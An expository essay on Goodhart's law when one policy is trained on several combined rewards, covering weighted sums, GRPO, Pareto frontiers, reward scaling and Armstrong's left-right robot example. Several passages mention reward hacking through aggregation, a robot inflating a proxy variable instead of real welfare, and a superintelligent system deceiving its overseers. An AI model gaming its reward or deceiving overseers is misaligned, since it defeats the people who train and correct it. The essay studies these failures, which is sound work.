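# Goodhart's Law When One Policy Serves Several Reward Functions

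## One policy, several reward functions and one score

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise the measure hard. Much of AI training consists of optimising measures. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of a system's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Most useful systems have more than one reward function. A chatbot should give correct answers and keep them short, it should handle algebra as well as translation, and its users disagree about what a good answer looks like. Training needs a single number to increase, so engineers combine the rewards into one score, which can rise while one of the rewards falls.

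Suppose that policy A, one version of a model, succeeds on 60% of its attempts at each of three tasks, so its scores are (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Policy B scores (0.95, 0.95, 0.05). B averages 0.65 and A averages 0.6, so anyone who ranks them by average picks B, even though it almost always fails the third task. This happens even assuming that all three measurements are accurate, because B's gains of 0.35 on each of the first two tasks outweigh its loss of 0.55 on the third. A would rank higher if the third task counted for more than about 39% of the total and the other two split the rest equally.

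### Policies, returns and the weighted sum

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to a probability distribution over what it does. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write it as a function π that gives every action a probability in every state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action can be the whole answer. The return of one run is the total reward along the way, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, and the expected return is its average over all the runs that the policy might produce:

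$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If the system gives one answer and gets one reward for it, the sum has a single term, and the expected return is the average reward per answer. The values of 0.6 and 0.95 for policies A and B are expected returns in this sense.

Now let there be K reward functions, the component rewards. A policy then has a list of K expected returns, and lists do not line up from worst to best the way numbers do. A beats B on the third task and loses to it on the other two. Without further information, one can only discard the policies that some other policy improves on at no cost to any component, which leaves the Pareto-optimal ones. Choosing among those takes an aggregate reward, a single number made from the components, and the usual choice is a weighted sum:

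$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,J_i(\pi),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i=1$$

Each weight fixes how much one unit of its component adds to the total, and equal weights give the plain average. People use a weighted sum mostly for practical reasons. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it turns the problem into one with a single reward, which standard algorithms already handle. The same paper warns that the sum may fail to capture the behaviour people wanted.

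The true objective is what the designers or users actually want, whether or not any reward measures it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. Component rewards are generally proxies already. For example, the share of tests a program passes is a proxy for whether the program works. The aggregate adds another layer of approximation, because its weights set how much of one component makes up for a lack of another, and those weights can be wrong even when every component is measured perfectly.

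### How GRPO uses the score

Many developers of language models now train them with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a group of G answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A reward function, or a combination of several, gives each answer a number, so that the group has rewards r₁ to r_G.
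3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update to the policy makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, as *COPO* (2025) puts it in plain words.

An older method, PPO, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. It also uses clipping to limit what a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and it penalizes the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

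For an example with two components, take a maths problem where an answer earns one point for being correct and one for using the required format. DeepSeek gave accuracy and format the same weight in this way when it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Four answers come back:

| Answer | Correct | Format | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
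| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1, and the squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Dividing their total by the group size, as in the formula in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), gives 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the first answer and away from the fourth. It does neither for the middle two, although one is right and the other is wrong, because GRPO works from the sums and both answers' sums equal the mean.

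Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two answers with 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) tries to fix this loss of information. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the GRPO objective alone can therefore look the same for a task the policy always fails as for one it always solves.

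A reward can also be a sum of this kind without anyone writing down weights. For general chat and instruction-following, *Ministral 3* (2026) used a language model to check each answer against a rubric, a list of separate requirements such as faithfulness to the prompt. The reward was the fraction of requirements the answer met. This weights every requirement equally, so on a ten-item rubric, missing any one item lowers the reward by 0.1.

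### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Exam marks, the usual example, track knowledge reasonably well until students have a strong enough incentive to raise them by other means, including cheating. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, take the law to predict that as training optimises a proxy harder, the true objective first improves and then declines.

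The researchers looked for that curve in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the law describes a common tendency with many exceptions. The percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, and I don't expect it to carry over to training language models.

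Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also favours lucky errors in the proxy, so the winners tend to be worse than their scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the two, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching students more. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with other goals, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

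These definitions assume a single measure, though Manheim and Garrabrant remark that several measures behave similarly. An aggregate reward is a single measure, so all four mechanisms can affect it. Policy B's 0.05 requires none of them. It is not a measurement error, and nobody has cheated. The average and the third task are a hackable pair, meaning that some change of policy (from A to B, for instance) raises the first and lowers the second. Whether this is a Goodhart failure depends on the true objective. It is one if the developers wanted a model that people could rely on for all three tasks, because the true objective then fell as the proxy rose, but not if they wanted the highest average success rate.

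### What the list of rewards stands for

The same three numbers can describe quite different situations, and a 0.05 is much worse news in some of them than in others.

In the example the components are separate tasks. Each prompt belongs to one task and is scored only by that task's reward function, so a task's weight works like its share of the training. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, this way on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and inferring patterns from examples. Ordinary GRPO, with the tasks sampled equally, reached an average accuracy of 52.0% but only 30.3% on the worst task. They argue that the average is the wrong target for a general-purpose reasoner because strong gains on some tasks can offset failure on others. Their argument is convincing if users will bring all three kinds of problem and can't tell which kind the model is bad at. It is much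 less convincing if hardly anyone will ask for the worst task, or if the developers can send those prompts to a different model.

When the components are instead qualities of one answer, every answer receives all the scores. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, grade solutions to maths problems for correctness, format and length. Under equal weights, a short, correctly formatted but wrong solution scores two points out of three, the same as a short, correct one in the wrong format. B's average is 0.65 whether its 0.05 is for correctness or for length, but in the first case B is close to useless, since good formatting has little value without a correct answer, and in the second it may be good at maths but long-winded. Yuan and colleagues stress that adding rewards together can cause this problem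 even when each reward is meaningful on its own.

The list can also stand for different people, in which case some people gain while others lose. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake with a dam. Farmers downstream need the operators to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake to stay within a certain range, and a fuller lake means a greater risk of floods. If B's third component is the shore, the average rises because the farmers benefit, even though the residents' homes flood. Choosing the weights here means deciding how much each person's interests count. Hayes and colleagues object to the common practice in which engineers adjust a reward function until the behaviour looks acceptable, partly because it leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to, say, a government. A score of 0.6 for one person also need not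 represent the same benefit as 0.6 for another, and the weighted sum can't show whether it does, however carefully it is constructed.

The components may also be rival guesses at a single true reward function, with the weights as the probabilities that each guess is correct. Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot that earns reward either for each turn it spends on a left-hand square or for each turn on a right-hand one. If left has a 50.1% probability of being correct and the robot can't learn more, the policy with the highest expected reward is to go left and stay there forever. This policy earns nothing if the other guess is true. But ignoring a false guess does no harm, whereas neglecting a real task or flooding a resident always does. With three equally likely guesses, policy B has a two-in-three chance of a true score of 0.95 and a one-in-three chance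 of 0.05, while policy A is certain to score 0.6. Whether B is the better choice depends on whether the scores already reflect how bad a 0.05 would be.

Actual training runs mix these cases. In its second stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* adds rewards for reasoning, for general requests and for sticking to one language in one formula. The first two rewards apply to different prompts, so they represent separate tasks, while the language reward applies to both kinds of prompt and measures a quality of the answer.

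DeepSeek added the language reward because the model kept mixing languages, especially English and Chinese, in its written reasoning. The reward is the proportion of words in the target language. The company found in its own tests that the reward made the model perform slightly worse, but kept it because people find the result easier to read. The developers of policy B could also say that they knowingly accepted a loss on their third task, and they might be right. It is hard to tell whether a low component score is a loss worth accepting or a sign that the aggregate is the wrong target.

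## How a weighted sum chooses between conflicting rewards

Whether B's 0.05 is an acceptable loss depends partly on which other policies were available to the developers. If one of them scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, then B is a bad policy and there is no need to debate the weights. So it makes sense to first consider which combinations of scores policies can achieve, and then which of those a weighted sum selects.

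### The achievable set and the Pareto frontier

One can plot a policy's K expected returns as a point in K dimensions. Doing this for every policy in the set Π of available policies gives the achievable set:

$$\mathcal{J}=\{(J_1(\pi),\dots,J_K(\pi)):\pi\in\Pi\}$$

One point dominates another if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, and the policies that produce these points are Pareto-optimal.

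Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in a fully specified problem with finitely many states and actions, the achievable set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Neighbouring corners nearly always differ in the action for just one state, so one can move along the frontier by changing the action in one state at a time.

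The set of achievable expected returns is convex because policies may randomise. If a policy flips a fair coin at the start and then follows one of two other policies to the end, its expected returns lie halfway between theirs. A biased coin can give any other point on the line segment between them.

### Every frontier policy maximises some weighted sum

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a single agent that acts for several people, companies or states. They assume that the agent can mix policies in the way just described, by choosing one at random at the start and sticking to it. Under that assumption they prove a lemma. If a policy is Pareto-optimal for two reward functions, then it maximises the weighted sum w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ for some choice of weights. The same holds for more than two. (Their version also covers people with different beliefs about the world, which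 matters for the later section on people who want different things from one model.)

The proof is easiest to see in a drawing. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards until it is about to leave the achievable set. For any point on the frontier, nothing achievable lies above it and to its right. Because the set also has no dents, some line through that point has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point maximises the sum.

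Weighted sums are harder to avoid than their critics sometimes suggest. If a committee that distrusts them votes for a policy on the frontier instead, some set of weights would have led to the same policy, provided policies can be mixed.

The converse, that every policy maximising a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, can fail when a weight is zero. Critch and Russell state their lemma as an "if and only if" but allow zero weights. If the first reward has all the weight, returns of (10, 0) and (10, 5) tie at 10, although the second pair dominates the first. A developer can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the neglected reward, or by keeping every weight strictly positive, so that any dominating policy has a higher sum. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, recall the standard result that positive weights guarantee Pareto optimality, while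 non-negative weights guarantee only a weak form of it, in which no other policy is better on every reward. Li and colleagues prove a criterion which implies that, in finite problems, strictly positive weights are also enough to reach the whole frontier.

### Compromises that no weights select

By the lemma, suitable weights exist for every frontier policy if mixing is allowed. Without mixing, no choice of weights selects some reasonable compromises. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a bit of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it provides something for clients with different interests.

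In a made-up example, the monthly returns in tonnes of copper and zinc are (10, 0) for the copper pit, (0, 10) for the zinc pit and (4, 4) for the mixed site. If copper has weight w and zinc has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The mixed site scores at least as high as the copper pit only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as high as the zinc pit only if w is at least 0.6, so no weights select the mixed site. With equal weights, each pit scores 5 and the mixed site scores 4, and any other weights raise one pit's score above 5.

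If the mixed site yields 6 tonnes of each metal instead, its sum is 6 whatever the weights, so it now has the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, with a tie at either end. But the choice changes abruptly at those ends. The equipment goes to the mixed site at w = 0.59 and to the copper pit at w = 0.61, so raising the weight by 0.02 cuts zinc from 6 tonnes to none.

When a policy makes many decisions, its behavior can change more gradually with the weight, because each decision may switch at a different weight. But they can also all switch at the same one. Suppose each of ten prompts forces a choice between one point of the first reward and one point of the second. With any weight above 0.5 on the first reward, the policy chooses the first reward on all ten prompts, and the returns are (10, 0). Someone who set the weight to 0.51 because they believed the two rewards matter about equally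 would get a policy that completely neglects the second.

The unreachable (4, 4) doesn't contradict the lemma, because the mixed site isn't Pareto-optimal once coin tosses are available. An owner who tosses a coin between the two pits expects (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Roijers and colleagues conclude more generally that if users accept randomised policies, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select are enough for any preference that never favours less of a reward. The rest of the frontier matters only if the policy must be deterministic and the preference isn't a weighted sum.

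A single neural network that makes predictions is deterministic in this sense, and Hu and colleagues show how a weighted sum can miss compromises in such a network. They analysed simple linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer is too narrow, the achievable set has dents, and some balanced solutions lie at the bottom of them. The researchers then trained 100,000 such models on three tasks that involved predicting torques in robot arms, giving the tasks random weights for each model. The results clustered where the model did well on only one or two tasks. Two methods that don't rely on a fixed weighted sum found balanced solutions in the middle, where the weighted sums had found none.

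The experiment used a hidden layer just one unit wide, and the theory covers only the narrowest layers and those one unit short of sufficient width. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, several other groups have found that well-tuned weighted sums match or beat the specialised methods. Their result shows that the dents can exist, but not how common they are in large models. They also propose training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input, which fills the dents in the same way as the mine owner's coin.

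### Units as hidden weights

Go back to the mixed site with 6 tonnes of each mineral, and suppose that the zinc foreman reports in sacks, three to the tonne. The returns become (10, 0), (0, 30) and (6, 18):

| Site | Copper, tonnes | Zinc, sacks | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper pit | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Zinc pit | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Mixed site | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Equal weights now send all the equipment to the zinc pit, though the ore in the ground hasn't changed. Multiplying a reward by 3 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 3, so "equal" weights here amount to 0.25 for a tonne of copper and 0.75 for a tonne of zinc. To get the mixed site back, the owner would have to set copper's nominal weight between about 0.67 and 0.82.

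Only the scale matters here. Adding 100 to the zinc return of every site would raise all three sums by the same amount without changing their order. But Li and colleagues warn that a reward with much larger numbers may dominate the sum even when its weight is small. If the foreman measures zinc in kilograms instead of sacks, the zinc pit returns 10,000, and a 1% weight on zinc is still enough to outweigh any return from copper.

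Roijers and colleagues point out that market prices can serve as weights for the minerals, because they convert both yields into money. Correctness and politeness have no market price. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, call this the calibration problem and list it as unsolved. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO doesn't solve it either. That step rescales the sum after the engineers have added the components, so a component with three times the scale still has three times the influence. Scale has further effects in trained networks when tasks share one network.

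### Why a coin flip can be worse than a certain compromise

The mine owner's coin flip gives the two clients (5, 5) on average, against a certain (4, 4). The coin flip is the better deal if the owner can stockpile the metal, because the monthly swings even out and both clients end up with more. But if each client needs a delivery every month, the coin flip leaves one of them with nothing every month.

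The two situations call for different formulas. Let ρ be the list of returns from one episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and let u be a utility function that turns such a list into a measure of how good it is. One can average first and then apply u, or apply u to every episode and then average:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\rho}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\boldsymbol{\rho})\big]$$

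Roijers and colleagues use an example in which u multiplies the two returns, so an episode is worth nothing if either return is zero. With the mine's numbers, averaging the returns before applying u gives the coin 5 × 5 = 25 and the mixed site 4 × 4 = 16. Applying u to each episode instead gives the coin 10 × 0 = 0 every month, while the mixed site still gets 16 and now ranks higher.

They recommend the utility of the average return when the same user runs the policy many times and returns accumulate, and the average utility when each episode affects a different person. Their main example of the second case is medicine. A policy that gives one patient full symptom relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may have excellent averages even though both patients have reason to be dissatisfied. At the time of their survey, they knew of no work on these problems that used average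 utility. Later work treats both formulas as standard. For example, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines the solutions to a problem under each.

Chatbots usually look more like the medical case. If half of a chatbot's answers are correct but rude and the other half are polite but wrong, it has respectable average scores for correctness and politeness, but few people would want to use it.

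Sometimes a policy can alternate between rewards within an episode instead of choosing one at random for each episode. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), that an agent can repeat forever. If the discount factor γ is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions earns more of both rewards than always taking the third. At γ = 0.9, the alternating policy earns about (15.8, 14.2) and the steady one earns (10, 10). Nobody loses out, because every episode contains plenty of both rewards.

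When u is a weighted sum, the two formulas always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A fixed weighting therefore reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. It also cannot favour a certain (5, 5) over a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because both have the same average weighted sum whatever the weights are. To favour the certain outcome, a developer has to combine the rewards differently within each episode, for instance by rewarding every answer with the product of its scores.

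### Three sources of conflict

So far we have taken the conflict between copper and zinc as given. Real conflicts between rewards have different causes, and only some of these conflicts are permanent.

Sometimes one output has to meet incompatible demands. For example, a user asks for a one-sentence statement of a tax rule that also covers every exception, and no such sentence exists. Similarly, a mine's equipment can be in only one place at a time, and the lake behind a dam has one water level for both farmers and residents. Telling the policy which rewards apply doesn't resolve the conflict, because all of them apply at once.

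In other cases, the policy could easily satisfy each reward if it had more information. For example, if a user asks when the football season starts, the right answer depends on whether they are in Ohio or Leeds. Critch and Russell formalise this kind of problem with a weighted coin that decides at the start whether the agent faces problem 1 or problem 2. The agent never observes the result. The expected payoff is then w₁J₁ + w₂J₂, where the weights are the probabilities of the two problems. If always giving the American answer earns (10, 0) and always giving the British one earns (0, 10), the policy has to favour one group of users.

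If the policy is told whether the user is American or British, its behaviour towards one group no longer restricts its behaviour towards the other, and each term of the sum can be maximised separately. The returns (10, 10) become achievable and dominate all others, so every set of positive weights selects them. Asking a clarifying question would have the same effect but take some of the user's time.

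The third source is the limited capacity of the network. In the linear networks that Hu and colleagues studied, the conflict depends on the width of the shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit all of them as well as any linear model could, and the frontier shrinks to a single point that any positive weights reach. If it has fewer, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. This conflict persists even though each task has its own output layer, which in effect gives the network the task label from the start, so removing it takes more capacity rather than more information. Consistent with this, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that, among larger models, those with more capacity often benefit more from learning several tasks jointly.

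These distinctions apply to policies A and B, which scored (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.95, 0.95, 0.05). Suppose the three tasks are as easy to tell apart as arithmetic puzzles and logic puzzles. A third policy could then answer like B on the first two tasks and like A on the last, scoring (0.95, 0.95, 0.6) and dominating both. If the network has enough capacity for this policy, neither A nor B was on the frontier, and B's developers can't defend the 0.05 as necessary for its high scores on the other tasks. If the three scores are instead for qualities of the same answer, the policies can't be combined this way, and B may be the best possible policy at those weights.

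### Is a single number enough?

Someone must eventually settle on one policy, which can suggest that a single reward would have been enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a related but more ambitious hypothesis, that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities associated with intelligence. They distinguish this from Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward. But they do hold that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

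Silver and colleagues' best argument for a single reward is that it lets an agent learn how to combine its abilities. Researchers on the board game Go used to work on openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had great trouble combining the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero trained on one reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence. Nobody had to decide how much a good opening was worth, because everything served the same goal. Silver and colleagues add that specialised formulations, including multi-objective learning, seldom generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

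Go is a favourable example for scalar reward because the players agree on what counts as winning. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that most real decisions have no such agreed score. It also reverses the argument about generality, on the grounds that a scalar reward is a list of length one, so methods for lists of rewards are the general case.

Some of their objections are weaker than they look. They are right that no linear weighting reaches a compromise in a dent of the frontier, which is the (4, 4) problem again. But mixing policies removes the dents, and a scalar reward doesn't have to be linear. The product of two scores is also a single number, and rewarding it selects the mixed site over the coin. A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues similarly argues that once someone has chosen a rule for turning the list into a number, the result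 is ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite lexicographic preferences, where no gain in speed, however large, can make up for any loss of safety. No single number can represent that ordering over all possible combinations of speed and safety. But with a finite list of policies, a weighted sum picks the same policy as the lexicographic ordering if the weight on speed is small enough. How small it must be depends on how close the safety scores are, which developers may not know in advance.

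*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a sharper theoretical objection. The paper concedes that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a scalar reward, because a fixed formula can combine them and the description of the agent's state can absorb weights that change with context. Constraints are harder to express, because a goal such as foraging exactly half the time may require a random policy, while a scalar reward always has at least one deterministic policy among its best. In the mine owner's case, tossing the coin ties with always digging copper when the weights are equal, so maximising the sum gives no reason to toss it, even if the owner really wants an average of 5 tonnes of each metal. The paper also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that lists of rewards can express strictly more than single rewards.

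The strongest argument for keeping the rewards separate is practical, and it holds even if a scalar could express the goal perfectly. A total of 10 might be 5 + 5 or 10 + 0, and an agent that receives only the total cannot tell how to adapt when the weights change. Vamplew and colleagues propose that agents learn about all the components and prepare good policies for many possible weightings. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must balance travel time against pollution credits whose price changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day may take too long, but the operators can prepare several plans in advance and pick one when they know the price. People also tend to find it easier to choose among actual options than to put numbers on hypothetical trade-offs.

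The same separation helps with oversight. In Vamplew and colleagues' scheme, people review what the chosen policy did, see which trade-off it made, and adjust the choice if they disagree. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never weighed an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar, then call a human or shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might still deceive its overseers.

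Current practice mostly uses a scalar reward. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they typically combine people's comparisons between answers into one reward, and *LEMUR* (2026) warns that this can conflate distinct criteria. The model's overseers then can't tell from the reward alone whether people disliked an answer for being wrong or for being curt.

Smith and colleagues suggest that using several objectives could reduce Goodhart failures, because each objective acts as a safety check on the others. For example, an agent that pursues happiness by locking people in a pleasant cage would lose points for autonomy. They also acknowledge that more objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, which may make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. The strength of the check depends on the rule that combines the scores. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in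 happiness offsets the loss of all autonomy. Smith and colleagues therefore favour non-linear rules that penalise losses more heavily than they reward gains of the same size.

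## When leaving a reward unserved is the best policy

Rules that penalise losses heavily make it hard for a policy to abandon one reward for the others. Stuart Armstrong argues that abandoning one is sometimes right, and uses the left-right robot to show when. His argument depends on several premises, and most of the disagreement is about how often they all hold.

### The case for going left

The robot stands on a row of three squares and can move one square or stay put on each turn. It is 50.1% sure that each turn on the left square gives a reward of 1 and 49.9% sure that each turn on the right square does instead, and it can't learn more about which is true.

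Over a long run, the best policy is to go left and stay there, which has an expected return of 0.501 per turn, compared with 0.499 for staying right. Dividing the time between the two ends is worse than staying at either, because the robot gets no reward while it crosses the middle. If it spends 100 turns at each end before crossing, it is rewarded on 100 of every 202 turns, or about 0.495 per turn, whichever guess is true.

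Armstrong defends this policy, although it looks like a textbook Goodhart failure because a tiny difference in confidence makes the right square irrelevant. He imagines an agent that cares only about the right square and doesn't yet know the probabilities. The agent knows that the robot will be unsure between the agent's reward and one other, that the robot can't earn both at the same time, and that either reward is equally likely to turn out the more probable one. It should want the robot to serve only the more probable reward, because an even chance of 1 per turn is worth 0.5, which is more than 0.495. An agent that cares only about the left square would agree. Both accept the rule ex ante, before they learn the probabilities, and only the loser objects ex post, once it knows them.

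This agreement does not depend on the 50.1%. As Armstrong notes, both agents would be just as happy with a robot that always served the less likely reward, or one that picked at random. Their consent is a reason to serve one reward exclusively, but only the expected return favours the left one. Both reasons are weak here. Shuttling in long stints lowers the expected return by little more than 1%, so anyone with a mild preference for a robot that is certain to earn something would accept that loss. At 90% confidence in the left square, shuttling would lower the expected return by 45%.

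### Where the argument breaks down

Going left serves the likeliest guess and also maximises the sum of the rewards weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong defends only maximising the weighted sum, which can require a different action from serving the likeliest guess. Suppose the robot gives 40% probability to a guess that rewards going left and 30% to each of two guesses that reward going right. Serving only the likeliest guess sends it left for an expected reward of 0.4 per turn, when it could go right for 0.6.

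The agreement also requires the true reward to have an even chance of being the favourite. But learning systems tend to be biased towards simple explanations, and a simple proxy leaves out much of what people want. If more complex guesses get lower probabilities, the true reward usually won't be the favourite, and people who care about it have no reason to accept a rule that serves favourites. At worst, the true reward isn't on the list, and then no choice of weights can help. Armstrong considers this probably the most important problem to solve. Armstrong's later essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) gives the example of an AI whose target depends only on world GDP and human survival, where no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness.

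Knowing that a proxy is imperfect doesn't help much if the errors could go either way. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), also by Armstrong, writes the true reward as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If every possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite, the expected error is zero for every policy, so the agent simply maximises V. But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually also know that maximising the proxy does harm. In a nail factory, V might count straight pieces of metal while U counts real nails, so maximising V produces a lot of metal and few nails. The opposite error would mean that people want twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which is absurd. Once the agent rules out candidates like that, the expected error differs between policies, and the agent no longer maximises V alone. The improvement may be small, because, as one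 commenter pointed out, the agent can look for another policy with an extreme score on V, and what it knows about the first policy may reveal very little about the second.

A robot can also neglect the true reward because it is hard to increase. Giving people flourishing lives is difficult, whereas raising a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" may be easy. If the robot finds both guesses at the true reward plausible, it will put most of its effort into the variable, where the same effort produces more reward. When there are many guesses, some are bound to be easy, and the robot will pursue those unless they are very unlikely. Armstrong proposes normalisation, which means rescaling all the rewards to a comparable range, and says that this removes the problem entirely but introduces small distortions. That seems optimistic, because developers need to know a reward's highest achievable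 value to rescale by it, and in some of the cases Armstrong has in mind, a reward climbs far higher than anyone foresaw.

### Diminishing returns

In the original example, the robot's thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as its first. Armstrong changes this so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there pays

$$\frac{1}{\log n+1}$$

With natural logarithms, the payment is 1 after one turn, about 0.30 after ten and about 0.13 after a thousand. The payment soon declines so slowly that the total grows almost linearly. Armstrong also discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1. Without discounting, no policy would be optimal, because maximizing reward would require infinitely many turns on the left followed by infinitely many on the right.

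For any such γ, and any probabilities above zero, the optimal policy now visits both squares infinitely often. While the robot stays on the left, its next reward there shrinks towards zero but the rewards on the right stay the same size, so a trip to the right eventually becomes worthwhile.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the right-hand guess has a probability of 1%, a turn on the right never earns an expected reward above 0.01. A turn on the left earns an expected 0.99/(log n + 1), which stays above 0.01 until log n reaches 98, so the robot remains on the left for more than 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly keep the robot's turns balanced when the guesses are about equally likely, but almost never lead it to serve an unlikely one.

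Developers would therefore need to know how fast the returns diminish, and a commenter on Armstrong's essay doubted that they could infer this. The commenter added that if the robot averages over several candidate curves, those that flatten slowly will probably dominate the average. Armstrong proposed normalising those curves as well.

Still, diminishing returns explain a good deal of the unease about extreme policies. Armstrong observes that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun isn't equivalent to an ideal one. Trading a little fun for a little more friendship may leave the world just as good, but making that trade a million times would typically make it much worse. Diminishing returns can also reverse the ranking of policies A and B, which scored (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.95, 0.95, 0.05). If the scores come from three equally likely guesses, B has the higher expected score.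 But if the real value of a score is its square root, A is worth about 0.77 and B about 0.72.

### Gains and losses from trade between rewards

So far, no square has given a reward under both guesses. Armstrong next adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 if the left-hand guess is true and 0.5 if the right-hand guess is true, along with its mirror image. The first of these has an expected reward of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.600, compared with 0.501 for the left square. The robot therefore chooses the compromise, even though it has no concern for fairness. It would prefer the left square only if it were more than 62.5% sure of the left-hand guess.

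In another version, the new square pays 1.5 under the left-hand guess and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and there is again a mirror-image square. Its expected value is 0.501 × 1.5 − 0.499 × 0.1, or about 0.702, so the robot goes there, even though the robot does harm if the right-hand guess is true. It would still prefer this square to the left one if the penalty were −0.5. Even an agent that cared only about the right-hand reward would accept this in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is worth 0.7.

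Putting these squares on one board makes them easier to compare:

| Policy | Pays if left is true | Pays if right is true | Expected return at 50.1% | Expected return at even odds | Lower payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuttle in stints of 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Compromise square | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Harmful square | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

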